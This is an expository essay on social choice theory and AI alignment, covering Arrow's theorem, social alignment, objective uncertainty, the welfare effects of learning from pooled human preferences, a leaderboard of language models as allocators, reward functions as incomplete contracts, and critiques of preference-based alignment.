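Asking people to rank outcomes is easier than measuring their utilities. In 1950 Arrow considered rules that combine individual rankings into a social ranking. He required a rule to work for any rankings people might have, to produce a complete and transitive social ranking, and to satisfy the weak Pareto principle. He also required the social ranking of any two options to depend only on how people rank those two.

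Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, only a dictatorship satisfies all these conditions, meaning that society always adopts one person's strict preferences. Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. The Borda count fails the last condition, since removing one kind of college advice reversed the order of the other two.

Arrow's rules can't use information about how much is at stake for each person. Suppose Ann and Ben each want their own roof repaired first. Their rankings are the same whether the rain is falling on Ben's bed or on an empty shed. Sen showed that cardinal utilities don't help unless we can compare them between people. We can add up gains and losses if we can compare them between people, and we can find the worst off if we can compare how well off people are. Arrow's theorem therefore explains why utilitarians have to compare people's gains and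 losses, but it doesn't refute utilitarianism.

Korinek and Balwit go further and conclude that society generally can't provide the complete preferences their ideal requires. The theorem alone doesn't establish this, since it leaves room for rules that compare welfare. But people disagree about those comparisons too, so the conclusion may still be right in practice.

One proposal is to use whatever agreement people already have about which options are better. People might all rank A above B and A above C without agreeing on how B compares with C. Under this proposal, a system is socially aligned if its choices never contradict the partial ranking that society accepts. Larger groups usually agree on less, so the ranking for a country would usually leave more pairs of options unranked than the ranking for a club.

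Korinek and Balwit would also accept near-universal agreement, to fill in more of the ranking. This can bring back cycles. Suppose ten equally large groups rank ten options, each starting one place further along the same circular list. Nine groups in ten prefer the first option to the second, nine in ten prefer the second to the third, and so on, until nine in ten prefer the tenth to the first. A rule that requires only 90% agreement would include all ten preferences, which form a cycle.

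Requiring universal agreement avoids cycles but can leave out harms that social alignment should cover. A machine that followed this rule at the dye works could produce 6 units, the same output allowed by the official who relied on the Pareto test.

This is one reason Korinek and Balwit turn to norms and regulation. Someone has to settle the conflicts that individual preferences leave open, and societies already do this through customs, rights, laws and taxes. Once a system does what its operator wants, the operator also has little reason to pay for social alignment and may treat it as an afterthought. Korinek and Balwit propose assessments of an AI system's effects, like those governments require before building an airport, so that regulators know which harms to regulate.

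Norms also determine which externalities are acceptable. When two companies' AI systems compete for customers, each imposes large losses on the other company. Korinek and Balwit still count both systems as socially aligned, because society permits competition within the law.

Existing norms may not be enough when AI makes a harmful activity cheap. Mass surveillance once required so many people that cost alone kept it in check, but now it needs legal limits. Korinek and Balwit also favour rules that apply directly to AI systems, since an operator may ignore the law or fail to control the system. Such rules could be easier to enforce. Testing one lending algorithm for bias, for example, is easier than testing hundreds of loan officers.

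### Uncertain objectives

A designer could instead make the machine uncertain about its objective. Peter Eckersley argued for this in his 2019 paper *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. Philosophers have proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy all of several requirements that each seem compelling. Eckersley concluded that machines making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have an objective function in the strict mathematical sense.

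A version of Derek Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox shows the kind of conflict involved. Compare three populations:

| Population | Lives | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 1,000 billion |
| B | The same 10 billion at 101, plus 2,000 billion at 1 | 3,010 billion |
| C | The same people as in B, all at 2 | 4,020 billion |

B seems better than A, because everyone in A is better off in B, and the added people have lives worth living. C seems better than B, because the same people as in B have more total welfare and share it equally. But many people think A is better than C, since otherwise they would have to accept the Repugnant Conclusion. These three judgements form a cycle.

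Eckersley considered two ways to represent uncertainty. The machine could have a partial ranking that leaves at least one of these comparisons open, or it could assign probabilities to several complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the three judgements, so the three probabilities of violation must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be a third or more. Eckersley proved lower bounds of this kind on how much uncertainty the impossibility theorems require.

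The machine still has to act. If it gives each judgement a probability of two-thirds and follows the more probable side of each comparison, it reproduces the original cycle. If it averages the values that the rankings assign, it has an ordinary value function again. Uncertainty helps most when the machine can ask people or wait. Eckersley conjectured, but did not prove, a link between uncertainty in objectives and severe unintended consequences.

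Korinek and Balwit cite Eckersley for the claim that adding up utilities can lead to a Pareto-dominated outcome, meaning one that is worse for someone and better for nobody than some alternative. This can't happen for a fixed group of people with positive weights, because the alternative would have a higher sum. The paradox above depends on adding people to the population.

### Who gains when a model learns from everyone?

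Companies that train language models on people's choices are already combining preferences, whether or not they have a social welfare function in mind. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) work out how this affects each person's welfare.

In their framework, a model repeatedly chooses between two responses. Each person n has a list of numbers θₙ for how much they value each feature of a response, such as its length. For each query, let α be the difference in features between the two responses, and p the probability that the model chooses the first. The model's *impact* is

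ψ = average of α · (p − ½),

and person n's welfare is θₙ · ψ, which multiplies the two lists feature by feature and adds up the results. The ½ sets the zero point at a model that picks responses at random. Welfare is a complicated function of the model's internal parameters, but it is a simple linear function of ψ. Finding the best model for a weighted sum of welfare therefore becomes a standard problem in linear optimisation. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem as their reason for using a weighted sum.

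Suppose ten people use a chatbot that can add a safety warning to its answers. Eight find the warning slightly annoying and value it at −1, while two badly need it and value it at 9. The average value is 1, so a utilitarian would always include the warning.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning from human feedback instead has the same impact, on average, as picking a random person for each query and copying their choice, if the training queries match the ones the model later receives. If everyone always chooses the response they prefer, the chatbot includes the warning 20% of the time.

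| Method | Chance of a warning | Each of the eight | Each of the two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian optimum | 100% | −0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Learning from pooled choices | 20% | 0.3 | −2.7 | −3 |
| Highest total with nobody below −0.25 | 75% | −0.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Highest total with nobody below 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with the utilitarian optimum, pooled learning leaves each of the two people 7.2 worse off and each of the eight 0.8 better off. The total is 8 lower, which Wojtowicz and colleagues call the welfare loss. In general, people lose when their preferences point in the same direction as the difference between the two impacts.

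They use the term "alignment externality" only for the effect of one person's data on somebody else. In the example, including one of the eight in the training data lowers the chance of a warning from 22.2% to 20%. The other seven gain about 0.16 in total, but the two people lose 0.4. Including one of the two raises the chance from 11.1% to 20%, so the other gains 0.8 and the eight lose about 0.71.

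A designer can limit harm by setting a floor on everyone's welfare, as in the last two rows of the table. This gives the same result as maximising a sum with extra weight for the people at the floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a limit on how much the rest of the group can lose by accommodating any one person.

These tools require honest reports. Copying the choice of a randomly selected person gives nobody a reason to lie, because a person's report matters only if that person is selected. If the training data also reflect how strongly people feel, people can gain by exaggerating, as in the laundry example. But Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the share of welfare lost by copying random people can come arbitrarily close to 100% when a small group feels strongly and a large majority leans weakly the other way. They also prove that the loss is small if everyone's preferences are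 close to the average.

They estimated this loss from four sets of human choices. The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the shares of people who favour each option.

| What people chose between | Majority margin | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|
| Patients waiting for a kidney | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Chatbot responses | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Recipients of donated food | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Victims in a driverless-car dilemma | 0.41 | 41.8% |

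Among the 2,387 people in the data on chatbot responses, some would have been worse off under pooled learning than with a random model, and this was true for some even under the utilitarian optimum. A welfare floor protected them but lowered average welfare. Most of the decrease was due to a small number of people with unusual preferences.

The estimates for individual pairs of people are less reliable. When Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the externalities twice, from two random halves of each person's choices, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39 for chatbot responses and 0.08 for the driverless-car dilemma.

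The framework also compares people using a strong assumption, that those who choose more consistently have stronger preferences. Someone who always picks the shorter answer therefore seems to care more about length than someone who agonises over a kidney cares about the kidney. If choices were perfectly consistent, we could not infer from them how much the warning matters, as happened with the students who needed the grant. The designer who sets the weights and floors therefore has considerable power. Wojtowicz and colleagues reply that companies already exercise this power when they decide whose choices to collect.

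### Language models as allocators

A language model can also distribute things without anyone giving it a social welfare function. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested how 20 models do this. Each model assigned a sequence of 50 questions in mathematics or general knowledge to 12 smaller language models of varying ability. If a recipient failed, the allocating model could try another. Shi and colleagues treated each assignment as a job opportunity, so recipients with more assignments counted as better off. They repeated this with 63 sequences, each designed so that the same recipients tended to do well throughout.

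Efficiency was the number of correct answers divided by the cost of producing them. Fairness was 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If 6 of the 12 recipients shared all the work equally, fairness would be 6/12 = 0.5. The overall score multiplied fairness by efficiency, much as GTALIGN multiplied the scores for user and model. Shi and colleagues also tested some simple rules.

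| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| One of the most efficient recipients | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Every model was more efficient and less equal than random choice, and 15 of the 20 scored lower than it did. Shi and colleagues describe this as a strong utilitarian orientation, but the models weren't very good at achieving efficiency. The most efficient one reached 69.46, little more than half of what the simple rule achieved. Some models with high ratings for general conversation gave too much weight to recipients' initial ratings and too little to their results.

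"Utilitarian" is also a questionable label. A utilitarian adds up welfare, and in this test a recipient's welfare comes from having work, not from answering efficiently. If extra work is worth less to recipients who already have plenty, total welfare is higher when work is shared equally. For example, if welfare is the square root of the number of tasks, two recipients with 5 tasks each have a total welfare of about 4.5, while two with 9 and 1 have a total of 4. An allocator that favours efficient recipients is maximising output, which benefits whoever wanted the answers.

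Small changes to the instructions affected the allocations. When DeepSeek-V3 had to explain each decision in a single sentence, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Shi and colleagues also tried four kinds of persuasion on ten of the models. Promising rewards for equality raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by 7.28. Threatening penalties for inequality raised fairness by the same amount and lowered efficiency by 6.26. Appeals to evidence raised fairness by only 0.03, and appeals to the value of fairness raised it by only 0.02. The largest change came from threatening Claude Sonnet 4 with penalties, which raised its fairness by 0.23 and lowered its efficiency by 17.92.

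Shi and colleagues conclude that the models are highly susceptible to influence, though the average effects are modest. A promise of rewards for equality is also evidence of what the operator wants, so a model's response to it could be a sign of direct alignment. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. But if a sentence in the prompt can change how a model trades equality against output, whoever writes the prompt chooses part of the social welfare function.

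### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that anyone could write a complete objective for a machine, no matter how good the economics is. They compare a reward function to an employment contract. A complete contract would specify what the worker receives for every action in every circumstance, but real contracts never do. A promise to deliver peas on Tuesday for $200 usually doesn't mention what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Contracts are incomplete because the parties can't foresee everything, writing it all down costs too much, and courts can't verify some of what matters.

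Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider mistakes in them "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Economists have studied how to design incentives when a contract has gaps. If an employer can measure only part of a job, a strong reward for that part draws effort away from the rest. It may then be better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to tie their pay to test scores. This advice is harder to apply to machines, because a teacher on a fixed salary may still want to teach well, while a constant reward gives a machine no basis for choosing one action over another.

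Another remedy is to sell the firm to the worker, who then bears all the consequences that a decision has for the firm. For a machine, this would mean a reward based on everything its owner cares about. A system that labels photographs, for example, could lose reward when an offensive label drives away users and advertisers. The method can't help the laundry, because a machine that owned the dye works would still produce 6 units.

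Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that incomplete contracts work because people fill the gaps with norms. A person hired to do the box-moving robot's job would walk around the vase even if the contract didn't mention it, because they would expect to pay for any damage, lose future work, or feel ashamed if they broke it.

The right action depends on the circumstances. If a machine breaks a vase while carrying boxes of equipment for trauma patients, nobody will mind, unless perhaps the vase is sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing these norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want machines that can predict which actions a community would condemn and count the expected condemnation against those actions.

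They distinguish learning norms from learning preferences. A norm is a stable pattern in how a group behaves, and it may not match what the group's members want. Everyone in an office might dislike wearing a suit but wear one because they expect the others to disapprove if they don't.

A welfare economist could reply that if everyone would prefer to stop wearing suits, the norm is bad, and we need a standard other than the norm to judge it. Likewise, in a town where factories have always released dye into the river, nobody condemns it, so a machine that learned the local norms would give the laundry's losses no weight. A social welfare function can show that the town should change its norm. R. M. Hare proposed a similar division of labour for utilitarians, who would follow simple rules in everyday decisions and calculate carefully when choosing those rules. The machine could then avoid vases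 without calculating anyone's welfare.

### Are preferences the right starting point?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to what the social welfare function adds up. It criticises four assumptions, which it calls the *preferentist* approach: that people act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that aligning a system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and that aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences.

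In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and do so differently in different situations. If a friend asks why you prefer one job to another, you might say that it is more honest work. A utility function records the ranking but not the concept of honesty, which you would use to judge a third job. People may also have values that they don't trade off against each other, so their preferences can be incomplete. And expected utility theory can't determine which preferences are acceptable, as Harsanyi already conceded by excluding malicious ones.

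Combining many people's preferences may also produce a result that does not track welfare, and it gives people incentives to misreport their own. Developers also mix judgements about a single standard, such as harm, with overall preferences, a problem similar to that of hidden context.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead give each AI system standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have everyone with a stake in the system negotiate them. A medical assistant, for instance, might follow the norms of confidentiality without anyone working out how much each patient values privacy.

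In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) looked for these assumptions in 94 widely cited papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, 87% relied at least implicitly on maximising utility, and 91% did not state whose values the system should follow. Smart and colleagues also describe a trend towards "alignment without humans", in which AI models replace people as the source of judgements.

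The method partly explains these results. Smart and colleagues selected from papers that cited four influential ones, including the best-known papers on learning from human preferences, so the selected papers were likely to use preferences too. The people who classified the papers agreed 84% of the time on whether a paper maximised utility, but only 53% of the time on whether it described values in their social setting, which is close to chance.

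Smart and colleagues go further than Zhi-Xuan and colleagues by tracing the problem to economics, which they say assumes people are self-interested and have fixed values. They recommend learning from anthropology, which studies values as part of a way of life. The anthropologist David Graeber, for example, suggested that value is how people represent the importance of their actions to themselves, in a form that their society recognises.

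Part of this criticism does not apply to welfare economics, which can represent concern for others and incomplete rankings, and can add up welfare instead of preferences, as Hänni's planner did. The criticism applies better to common engineering practice, where developers train one reward model on brief comparisons and may not have counted the people who made them. Only 29 of the 94 papers reported how many people had made the judgements.

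A welfare economist can also ask how the negotiations over standards would work. The outcome would depend on who takes part and what happens if they fail to agree, as it did when the laundry bargained with the dye works. People who aren't born yet can't take part, although a social welfare function can include their welfare.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also answer this by suggesting contractualist methods, which look for principles that people could accept as individuals. Suppose 201 people each have a welfare of 100, and a policy would raise 200 of them to 101 and reduce the other to 0. The sum rises by 100, so a utilitarian approves. A contractualist can say that the person reduced to 0 has a far stronger complaint against the policy than anyone else has against forgoing it.

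A social welfare function can agree with the contractualist if it gives priority to the worse off. For example, the policy lowers the sum of the square roots of people's welfare from 2,010 to about 2,009.98. But suppose nobody yet knows who will lose, and everyone has an equal chance. Each person's expected welfare is then about 100.5 with the policy and 100 without it. If their welfare numbers are also their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, all 201 people want the policy, but a machine that maximises the sum of square roots will not choose it.
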